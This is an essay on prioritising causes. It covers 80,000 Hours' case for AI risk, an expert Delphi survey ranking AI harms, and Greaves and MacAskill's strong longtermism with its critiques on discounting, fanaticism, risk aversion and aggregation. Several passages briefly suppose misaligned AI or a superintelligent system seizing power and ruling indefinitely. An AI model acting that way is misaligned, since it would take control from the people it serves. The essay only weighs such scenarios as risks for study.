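Whoever scores a set of problems has to decide what counts as one problem. "AI" has a larger scale than "AI-enabled fraud" because it includes the fraud and everything else AI might do. By the same reasoning, "computers" would be a bigger risk than AI and "electricity" bigger still, but nobody thinks this is a reason for a foundation to prioritise electricity.

A broad label increases the scale of a problem but not the amount of harm that an extra dollar prevents. Suppose that cloned voices and forged documents each do 1,000 units of harm, and that $1 million prevents 20 units of the first harm or 4 units of the second. Grouped as "AI fraud", they do 2,000 units of harm, and $1 million divided equally between them would prevent 12. A rival cause where $1 million prevents 15 units would rank above AI fraud but below cloned voices, so a funder could change whether the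 rival ranks first just by changing the headings.

80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because malaria is an especially promising part of it. *Effective Altruism* makes a similar point about climate change. The world spent about $600 billion on the climate in 2020, so the problem as a whole is hardly neglected, but particular programmes still are, such as persuading conservatives to support climate policy.

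Causes that overlap are harder to compare, as a dispute over 80,000 Hours' profile of nuclear weapons showed. Critics argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so nearly every route from AI to catastrophe involves some more concrete danger. If an AI system helped to start a nuclear war, the deaths could be counted under AI, nuclear weapons or both. Counting them only under AI would make nuclear weapons look like a smaller problem, although the war would be the same. 80,000 Hours tries to allow for such links by estimating both direct and indirect risks. One critic said that it often set the indirect risk at ten times the direct risk and that this seemed arbitrary.

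Comparing specific projects would avoid much of this. A hotline between two nuclear powers does the same amount of good whether its sponsor classifies it as AI or nuclear weapons work. Projects within one cause are also easier to compare because their benefits are measured in the same units. But a foundation that compares only anti-fraud projects has already chosen to work on fraud, presumably without asking whether another cause would be better.

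### 80,000 Hours' case for AI

80,000 Hours currently gives a five-step argument for putting AI first. AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields. This could transform society as deeply as farming or industry did. The change could take decades or less, especially if AI systems begin to improve AI research itself. A change that fast would bring severe dangers, including existential ones. Finally, work on those dangers is tractable but neglected. The organisation adds that people who reject the claim about labour can still worry about AI, because a narrow tool that doesn't transform the economy could still help someone design a biological weapon.

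The paper acknowledges that the process could stall for lack of chips, energy or data, or because some essential jobs prove hard to automate. It argues that preparing would be worthwhile even if a rapid transformation had only a 10% chance. A 10% probability reduces the expected scale of the problem by a factor of ten, but the expected scale is still large if the stakes are large enough. Much of that scale comes from effects on the far future, and whether those effects should dominate is a separate question.

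The probability of extinction matters in the same way. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. 80,000 Hours suspects both groups would give higher figures now. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight, or a little under two points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. Switching from the experts' figure to the forecasters' would therefore move AI below another problem if AI had led by one point, but not if it had led by six.

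80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on AI risks, compared with the 3,000 to 4,000 who work for the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. A 2025 count found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. The 80,000 Hours rubric gives a field with 1,000 full-time staff 6 out of 12 for neglectedness and a field with 10,000 staff 4, so AI would score about 5. That is far higher than global health would score, but still middling, so the case for prioritising AI risk has to rest mostly on scale and tractability.

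Tractability is the weakest part of the case. 80,000 Hours is optimistic because people choose how to design and deploy AI, and so have some influence over what happens. People also choose how to design and deploy nuclear weapons and coal power, yet progress on those problems has been slow. Some influence means the problem isn't hopeless, but it doesn't tell us whether doubling the number of people working on it would solve 10% of the problem or 0.01%, a difference of six points on 80,000 Hours' scale. 80,000 Hours also says that AI companies and politicians often lack incentives to put safety first. This is a reason for more people to join the field, as 80,000 Hours argues, but it is also a reason to expect slower progress.

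80,000 Hours explains on its list of problems that it gets its estimates mainly from researchers and advisers who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk. These people know the subject well, but many chose it because they already thought it was the most important. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if some had started out as specialists in other problems, such as fraud or malaria.

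### How experts rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study carried out with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

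The list contained 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, misaligned AI and environmental harm. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less measurable, such as democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

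These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
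| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and that all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with pragmatic efforts. For misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, the chance fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

These percentages are less catastrophic than they sound, because a risk could reach the top level through financial losses alone. When the researchers tested the survey, they had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panellists were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer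 for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

The averages are a poor guide to which of the five risks is worst. Only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom, even though the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. One reason is the 1-to-5 scale, on which a "substantial" harm (level 3) meant up to 99 casualties and a catastrophe (level 5) meant more than a million deaths. The catastrophe harms over 10,000 times as many people but counts for less than twice as much in the average. Estimating expected deaths would require weighting the levels very differently, and the risks with the highest chance of catastrophe would then probably score well above the rest.

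The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list rather than only their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose that category. Power centralisation followed with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The experts may have picked risks that were in the news, or they may have cared about harms the severity scale left out, such as emotional dependence.

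The choice of categories affects the ranking here as much as it does for 80,000 Hours. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Merging the two categories would presumably produce a single risk with a clear lead, while splitting "weapons and cyberattacks" might move each part down the list.

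MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the study as an attempt to identify which AI risks "matter most". In the framework's terms, the panel estimated something close to scale. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel how much money each risk already receives or how much good more money would do, and they state that they did not assess tractability.

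In the last two columns of the table, the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. This is only weak evidence that racing between companies is more tractable than concentrated power, because the survey didn't specify the pragmatic efforts or what they would cost, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The survey shows that specialists are very worried about weapons and cyberattacks, but a programme officer would still have to ask the people who work on these risks what they could do with a million dollars.

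## Do the stakes of the long-term future make smaller concerns insignificant?

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about harm over the next five years. Strong longtermists think such a short period leaves out most of what is at stake, because the people who could live after it may vastly outnumber everyone alive today. If a catastrophe would prevent all those lives, making it very slightly less likely might do more good than anything a funder could achieve against biased software or cloned voices.

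### From the size of the future to the next hundred dollars

Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead argued in 2013, from somewhat broader assumptions, that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term path. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to make the argument more rigorous and to show that non-utilitarians should accept it too. A later version of their paper appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), but the figures below come from the 2021 text.

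Greaves and MacAskill call their main thesis axiological strong longtermism. "Axiological" means that it concerns how good our options are, not whether anyone is obliged to choose the best ones. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to start about a hundred years from now. They judge options by what a person could reasonably expect when deciding, so a lucky accident doesn't count in an option's favour.

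Their argument starts with the number of people still to come. If humanity lasts another million years, in line with other mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, there will be

10,000 centuries × 10 billion = 100 trillion future lives.

The number of future lives would be far higher if people settled other planets or if computers could be conscious. In the paper's largest scenario, 10⁴⁵ digital beings fill the Milky Way. A small chance of a very large future population can add more to the expected number of lives than a large chance of a modest one. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. They also run the argument with 10¹⁸ lives and with 100 trillion (10¹⁴), the figure if humanity never leaves Earth.

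Next they estimate how much money reduces the risk of losing that future. For AI they assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. This is well below the median of 5% in two surveys, from 2008 and 2018. They then estimate that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes, so the billion would reduce the risk by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points.

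Multiplying this by 100 trillion lives gives a billion lives for a billion dollars, or 100 lives for every $100. For comparison, they take the best well-evidenced charity they know of, which hands out bednets against malaria and saves a life for about $4,000. They do the same for pandemics and for a search for the remaining large asteroids. Their estimates of the lives saved by $100 are as follows:

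| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If the future holds 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ lives, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every long-term project they consider saves more lives per dollar than bednets. If it holds 100 trillion, asteroid detection saves far fewer than bednets and pandemic preparedness slightly fewer, but AI safety saves 4,000 times as many. The larger figures depend on space settlement or conscious computers, so a reader who doubts both has to rest the argument on AI safety, where Greaves and MacAskill admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about what the money would achieve. Their estimate leaves a wide margin for error, though, since AI safety would still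 match bednets if $1 billion prevented one in 400,000 catastrophes instead of one in a hundred.

The comparison is between marginal values, so it isn't open to the objection that the future is large but nobody can affect it. But Greaves and MacAskill deny that present benefits are small in absolute terms. Calling malaria insignificant means measuring it against all of time, and most harms look small by that measure. Greaves and MacAskill also aren't sure their thesis would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

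### Counting only people alive now

To see how much work the far future does in the argument, we can leave it out. Here are three illustrative estimates of what $1 billion buys, with $5,000 as a round figure for the cost of saving a life now:

Risk reduction, counting 100 trillion future people: 100 trillion × 0.00001 = 1 billion lives

Risk reduction, counting only the 8 billion alive now: 8 billion × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives

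The best present-day charity: $1 billion ÷ $5,000 = 200,000 lives

If we count the far future, reducing the risk beats the charity by 5,000 to one. If we ignore it, the charity wins by more than two to one. The charity's lead would be larger still if we counted years of life instead of lives, because bednets mostly save young children. But if the same billion cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.001, it would save 800,000 of the people alive now, four times as many as the charity. Nobody knows the effect of the money to within a factor of ten, so anyone who ignores the far future should be unsure which is better.

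The figure of a billion lives also assumes that a person never existing is as great a loss as a death. Many people reject this. On what philosophers call person-affecting views, extinction is bad for those who die in it, but the absence of later generations makes nobody worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could make the future much worse without causing extinction. A superintelligent system that had taken power, or a dictator who used one to stay in power, might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasted. On most person-affecting views, improving those people's lives would be good.

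They depend much more on the assumption that a benefit doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. Suppose each year's delay made a life count 1% less. A future with 100 million new lives a year would then be worth only about 10 billion of today's lives, and the billion dollars would save the equivalent of 100,000 people, which is fewer than the charity saves. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided; in one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that the discount rate should be zero.

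Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, question whether the far future can make any difference to moral decisions. According to a summary by Tristan D (2024) in *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, they point out that people could see that abolishing slavery was right without looking centuries ahead. They think the same applies to existential risks, because the danger to people alive now and the next few generations is enough to make reducing them urgent. Lundgren clarified in the discussion that he doesn't deny that actions can benefit the far future, but thinks we needn't consider it to know that those actions are good.

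The arithmetic supports them about urgency. At $1 billion for 80,000 lives, reducing the risk costs $12,500 per life, and governments of rich countries routinely spend millions to prevent one death. A finance minister could approve the money without considering the far future, but she would have a harder time defending it as a priority over bednets. If we count only people alive now, spending $1 billion on reducing the risk saves more lives than spending it on bednets when it cuts the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points. If we count 100 trillion future people, a cut of 0.0000002 points is enough. For any project between those two figures, the better choice depends on whether we count future people.

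Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, replied in the same discussion that recommending the same things as ordinary morality is no objection to longtermism, especially since ordinary morality's adherents have mostly neglected existential risk. He added that he doesn't accept strong longtermism himself. His reply is fair to longtermism in general, but he concedes a good deal to Lundgren and Kudlek, since someone can argue for more work on AI risk without first settling how much the distant future matters.

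Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, made estimates that count only the next 120 to 180 years. Her colleague Clatterbuck (2024) reports them in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. In surveys, people who study existential risk typically expect an effective project to cut the risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars. Duffy also allowed for projects that do nothing or make things worse. In one of her scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and if it has one, only a 55% chance that the effect is good.

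She found that bednets did about as well as projects that cut the risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars, and that projects with much larger effects did 10 to 50 times better than bednets. Even on the most favourable assumptions, some of them very implausible, the advantage was only about a hundredfold. Campaigns to get hens out of cages did at least as well as existential risk work in every plausible scenario, if one accepts Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can suffer. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.001 points is at the bottom of the range in the surveys. At that figure, reducing the risk beats bednets only if the far future is counted, but at the top of the range it would beat them anyway.

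### Which decisions the argument covers

Some longtermists apply the argument very widely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, for example, has suggested that people should choose even what to talk about at dinner to promote goals that track the value of the far future. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the argument applies to far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. He addresses cases where long-term effects are supposed to "swamp" short-term ones, meaning that the best option's expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any option.

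Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that most actions have no large effect on the distant future. Larger effects are usually less likely, and an action's expected value depends on how quickly the probability falls as the effect grows. Suppose an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to saving ten lives. The chance that it does at least as much good as saving fifty lives is then less than one in a million. The chance that it does as much good as saving a trillion is above zero, but far too small to affect the expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that every action fits this curve, but he thinks anyone who says that an action has astronomical expected value should have to show that the action doesn't fit it.

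Greaves and MacAskill can meet this demand for some actions by pointing to what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. If we can now make the world more likely to settle into a good persistent state than a bad one, the effect won't fade. Thorstad accepts that American spending on asteroid detection in the 1990s may have been such a case.

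The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greaves and MacAskill defend their thesis only for the most important decisions, chiefly how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to choose. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal version that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one. The head of personnel's decision about whether to switch off the biased hiring software falls well outside the minimal version. Neither of her options is likely to affect the far future in any predictable way, so she has to compare them by their effects on the applicants and the firm, and by the cost of replacing the software. The size of the future gives her no reason to leave the software running. A foundation that could spend the same money on any problem in the world has more reason to take the far future into account.

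### If the danger never passes

The figure of 100 trillion future lives assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will usually survive for a very long time. Clatterbuck credits Ord and Thorstad with pointing out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high. Avoiding one catastrophe gains people little if another soon follows.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and 10 billion people live in each century that humanity survives. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected number of lives, counting this century's, is

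10 billion × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = 10 billion ÷ r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the formula gives 50 billion lives. Spending a billion dollars to cut this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points would then save 500,000 lives, which is more than the charity's 200,000 but far fewer than a billion. The formula gives 100 trillion lives only if the risk is one in 10,000 per century, yet Greaves and MacAskill put this century's risk from AI alone at one in a thousand or more.

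Under the formula, if the risk returns to the same level every century, abolishing it for one century is worth one century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. Abolishing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so the gain is r × (10 billion ÷ r), which is 10 billion whatever r is. Someone who thinks the risk is both high and permanent therefore can't argue that its size makes one century's safety worth more.

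Longtermists usually answer that we are living in a "time of perils", a period of unusual danger after which the risk will fall sharply, perhaps because people will have spread to other planets. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the risk later falls to one in 10,000 per century, the expected future still contains about 10 trillion lives, and a billion dollars still saves about 100 million of them. Mild scepticism therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it would be very weak for a reader who put the chance of a time of perils at one in 100,000.

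Arvo Muñoz Morán, another of Clatterbuck's colleagues, modelled how much the answer depends on such assumptions. He combined several scenarios for how risk changes over time with several for how value grows. In his model, a future with a time of perils and rapid growth in value, as people or digital minds spread through space, was 110 million times as valuable as one where risk and value per period never change. Clatterbuck concludes that nobody should state the value of the future with confidence. She adds that changing what kind of future people have may matter more than making sure they have one.

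### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it declines. There are good reasons for pessimism. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and the few studies that compare short and long forecasts find that the long ones are less accurate. Small differences in a complex system can have huge effects later. It is also hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the results of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

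However, a longtermist doesn't have to predict most of what happens. Tarsney focuses on attempts to put the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Someone who prevents human extinction can know nothing about the politics of the year 10,000 and still be right that, without her, there would be no people then. With AI, the hardest prediction is about the much nearer future, and a funder who gets it wrong will have failed long before the distant future. For example, a new safety rule might prevent a loss of control in 2040, or it might only move development to a less careful company.

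Tarsney built two models to test how much unpredictability weakens the case for longtermism. In one, humanity spreads through space, and in the other it stays on Earth and stops growing. He finds that the case looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it can make it depend on the sort of gamble that many people refuse to take.

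A related worry is that we may be missing important considerations that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never considered hastening the scientific revolution. They reply that a careful person can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility in her calculation and then act on her best estimate, as she does with ordinary ignorance. This shows that she can be rational, but a medieval longtermist could have reasoned the same way without making his plan any better.

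Their stronger reply is that a funder who doubts every current project can pay for research into which ones work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. Anyone who rejects the whole argument as hopeless would have to be nearly certain that no such opportunity exists or ever will.

*Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* raises a different difficulty. If some values can't be ranked against each other, the option with the larger expected value isn't necessarily the best. The essay instead favours combining minimum standards for duties to people alive now with some spending on remote catastrophes. Incomparability usually has limits, though. It may be impossible to say whether saving a dying language is better or worse than saving a hundred lives, but few people would hesitate to choose a million lives over the language. An advantage of 5,000 to one might likewise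 be large enough to overcome the difficulty, while the advantage of two or three to one that either side has on some of the estimates above might not be.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In Bostrom's 2009 story, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with an enormous number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however low he sets the probability, the mugger can promise enough days that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

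Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any certain, moderate one. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which one option saves a thousand lives for certain. The other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives, so its expected value is a million lives, a thousand times as many. Anyone who chooses the second option will almost certainly save no one, and a thousand people who could have been saved will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard the problem of fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

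If people ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, the result depends on how they divide up the risks. Suppose a ministry faces a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, which is above the threshold. If its analysts split the danger into twenty equally likely routes, each has a chance of one in two million, and the ministry ignores them all even though the total danger hasn't changed.

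Combining risks causes the opposite problem. A one-in-ten-million risk is below the threshold, but someone who takes it every day for thirty years has about a one-in-900 chance of disaster. The ministry could add up related risks before applying the threshold, but it would then need a rule for which risks are related and what period to add them over. Over a long enough period, almost any risk becomes too large to ignore.

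Other ways of avoiding fanaticism also have drawbacks. Greaves and MacAskill describe a sequence of gambles devised by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a guaranteed, moderate benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize, until the last offers an enormous prize with almost no chance of winning. If each gamble is better than the one before, then the last is better than the first, which is fanaticism. To avoid this, one has to accept that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the probability. That is also hard to believe, and research on whether a better theory exists is at an early stage.

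An AI catastrophe is much more likely than the mugger keeping his promise. Even the more sceptical group in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in 260. People take precautions against much smaller dangers without being thought fanatical. Drivers wear seat belts, for example, even though driving 500 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death.

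The chance that a given sum makes the difference is much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is still ten times the risk of that drive. At the same rate, the programme officer's $1 million has a one-in-100-million chance, and a private donor's $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry is more serious for individuals than for a whole society. But if a thousand foundations each refused to give $1 million because its own chance was too small, together they would turn down the one-in-100,000 chance that a government could reasonably take. A foundation can sensibly treat its grant as part of the larger effort if others are really contributing to it.

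Asteroid detection is more fanatical than AI safety by this measure, although the evidence for it is better. The paper's figures imply that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would cut the risk of extinction by about one in 300 billion. Asteroid detection ranks above bednets only because the paper multiplies that tiny chance by 10¹⁸ lives or more.

For AI, tiny probabilities mainly affect estimates of how many people will live in the future. The estimate of 10¹⁸ lives could depend on a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system. Someone who ignores such small chances can still use the estimate of 100 trillion lives if she also thinks the risk will fall after this century. She would then have a strong case for work on AI risk, but no reason to believe that this work is trillions of times better than everything else.

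### How risk aversion changes the ranking

Many people who don't mind small probabilities are still averse to risk. Clatterbuck distinguishes three forms of risk aversion, which lead to different rankings of causes. People who most want to avoid the worst outcomes favour work on existential risk even more than expected value would suggest. People who want to avoid wasting their money or making things worse lean towards global health, where a donation very probably does some good. People who dislike bets with unknown odds also lean towards global health.

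Greaves and MacAskill think this dislike of unknown odds is irrational. They add that even someone who has it should care about uncertainty in how the world goes, not in what her own donation achieves. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and paying for pandemic preparedness doesn't obviously make it more so. Clatterbuck became more averse to unknown odds through the research. She saw that many of the estimates depended on whether a chance was one in a hundred thousand, one in a million or one in a billion, and she didn't have the information to tell which.

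The possibility of backfire matters under all three forms of risk aversion. In Duffy's models, speculative projects with high expected value quickly became harmful on balance once she added an aversion to wasted effort or to unknown odds. They could also look bad to people who mainly fear the worst outcomes, if the chance of backfire was high enough. In biosecurity, Clatterbuck contrasts protective equipment, which would be useful even without a terrible pandemic, with laboratories that create dangerous viruses to study them. The laboratories' work might help prevent a catastrophe, but it might also cause one if the findings leaked.

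Her suggestions about AI are more tentative. She guesses that AI governance and testing are fairly safe choices, that a pause in development is riskier because it might let malicious groups get ahead, and that building more capable agents looks bad under several kinds of risk aversion. She also warns against assuming that extinction is the worst outcome, since people might survive for a very long time under a cruel dictatorship that used AI to stay in power. A cautious funder who wanted to avoid that would have to check whether the controls they were funding could also help a dictator.

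## If one risk has far more at stake, are we obliged to deal with it first?

Even if a funder settled all these doubts and concluded that work on loss of control would do more good than anything else she could fund, she might still wonder whether she has to fund it. The best option isn't always required. Giving a kidney to a stranger is usually better than keeping both, but few people think that keeping both is wrong. Some ways of doing good are also wrong. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Philosophers call the freedom to favour one's own interests a prerogative, and a ban on certain ways of doing good a side-constraint.

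Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about which options are best, so it doesn't settle whether a funder is obliged to deal with the larger risk first. Deontic strong longtermism does settle this, because Greaves and MacAskill define it as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, they ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future.

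### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill get from the axiological claim to the deontic one with two premises:

1. If an enormous amount of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and a person would give up comparatively little by choosing a near-best option, then she ought to choose one.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like that.

It follows that people ought to choose near-best options in those decisions. If axiological strong longtermism is true, those options are also near-best for the far future, so people ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future, which is the deontic version of strong longtermism.

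The first premise only prevents small considerations from outweighing much larger ones when a great deal is at stake, so someone can accept it and still think that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save her own child. Kant held that one shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong because a lie matters so little next to a life. In wartime, people also lose some of their usual freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families and stay out of danger.

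The second premise is most plausible for money that will go to charity anyway. The programme officer has to give her million to someone, so funding work on loss of control instead of fraud requires no sacrifice from her and violates nobody's rights. The premise is less secure when applied to how much of her own salary she should give away, or how much a country should spend on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to what morality can demand, rich societies are far from reaching it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, add that heavy demands are easier to justify when they fall on institutions. A ministry has no family to neglect, and we already expect legislators to set their friendships aside when they write laws. So a government might be obliged to put the far future first even if a private donor isn't.

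In *Staking Our Future* (2019), Mogensen argues against an early version of the first premise, which he calls the Stakes Principle. On this principle, when a lot of value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives usually matter so little by comparison that people ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen takes the principle to be about the amount of value alone. If stakes counted as high only when they outweighed everything else, the principle would be true by definition, but nobody could tell whether the future of humanity counts as high stakes without first deciding what we owe it. He thinks that the principle is false when read his way.

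### One death and a million headaches

His counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful shocks. Nobody can free him without cutting off a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Many people think we ought to free him at once, however many viewers would miss the match. But each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so with enough viewers, the total value of letting the match continue could be as large as we like. If we still ought to free Jones, or are even allowed to, then we aren't always obliged to choose the best option, even when a huge amount of value is at stake.

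Greaves and MacAskill's later wording makes an exception for serious side-constraints, but this doesn't obviously help. Leaving Jones where he is doesn't violate a side-constraint in the usual sense, because the people watching didn't trap him. If we called it a violation anyway, a critic could say the same about leaving a child to die of malaria.

One could also reply that freeing Jones is the best option, because no number of disappointed viewers adds up to his pain. Mogensen answers with a well-known argument. It would be better to spare a thousand people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and better still to spare a million people a pain slightly milder than that. After enough steps, we reach a vast number of people who miss the end of a match. If every step is an improvement, sparing them is better than sparing Jones.

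Mogensen denies that we could prove in the same way that we *ought* to leave Jones there, because "ought to do this rather than that" doesn't carry over from step to step as "better than" does. Suppose a runaway train is heading for five people. You ought to turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person in front of it, which would stop the train but leave him with a life barely worth living. If "ought" carried over, you would have to turn the train and kill him rather than push him. But he would survive the push, and nobody else would be worse off.

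So someone can agree that the viewers' enjoyment adds up to more than Jones's pain and still think we ought to free him. She then needs to say how small a harm must be before it stops counting against his. Theories of limited aggregation are attempts to answer that question.

Aggregation means adding up benefits or harms to different people to decide what to do. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives two reasons to be suspicious of it. If a million people each have a headache, nobody experiences the combined pain. It also seems disrespectful to a dying man to weigh his life against other people's minor discomforts. Some philosophers therefore refuse to add at all. They compare people's claims one pair at a time and help whoever has the strongest claim. But that would mean saving one person from death rather than ten people from losing the use of their arms and legs, which seems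 wrong.

Under limited aggregation, we may add up smaller claims only if each is strong enough to be relevant beside the strongest competing claim. Curran takes her test of relevance from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who bases it on how far people may favour themselves over others. You may let a stranger die to avoid becoming paralysed, so a claim to be spared paralysis is relevant beside a claim to be spared death. But you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to be spared one isn't relevant.

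Suppose we can prevent either one death or a million headaches, and that a headache is one hundred-thousandth as bad as a death. If we add everything up, the headaches come to

1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 deaths' worth of harm,

and we should prevent them and let the person die. Under limited aggregation we should save the person, and a billion headaches wouldn't change that. If the choice is between one death and ten cases of paralysis, each half as bad as a death, we may add:

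10 × 0.5 = 5 deaths' worth of harm,

so we should prevent the paralysis.

This gives the right answer about headaches, but it can also dismiss harms that are small for each person and very widespread. A faulty chatbot that wastes ten minutes for each of 100 million people uses up about 1,900 years of human time, and none of it counts beside a single death. Lost job interviews may not count either. A woman on her way to an interview who sees a child drowning has to stop and help, so by Voorhoeve's test her claim to the interview isn't relevant beside the child's claim to be saved. It would stay irrelevant if every employer in the country bought the biased hiring software. Someone who thinks the bias would then be a national scandal can reply that many of the women would lose years of work, and not only an interview. That reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the size of each woman's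 loss decisive and the number of women almost beside the point. (The number does count when the money would otherwise prevent something about as minor as a lost interview.)

### A slightly better chance for everyone

Limited aggregation may not favour a grant to prevent an AI catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would kill people, because such a grant usually makes only a tiny difference to each person's chance of dying.

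Suppose a government can pay for an operation on one child who will otherwise die, or for a safety measure that improves the chance of survival of each of 10 million people by one in 100,000. That is also the amount by which Greaves and MacAskill think a billion dollars would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The measure saves

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 lives in expectation,

so anyone who adds up expected benefits will choose it over the child.

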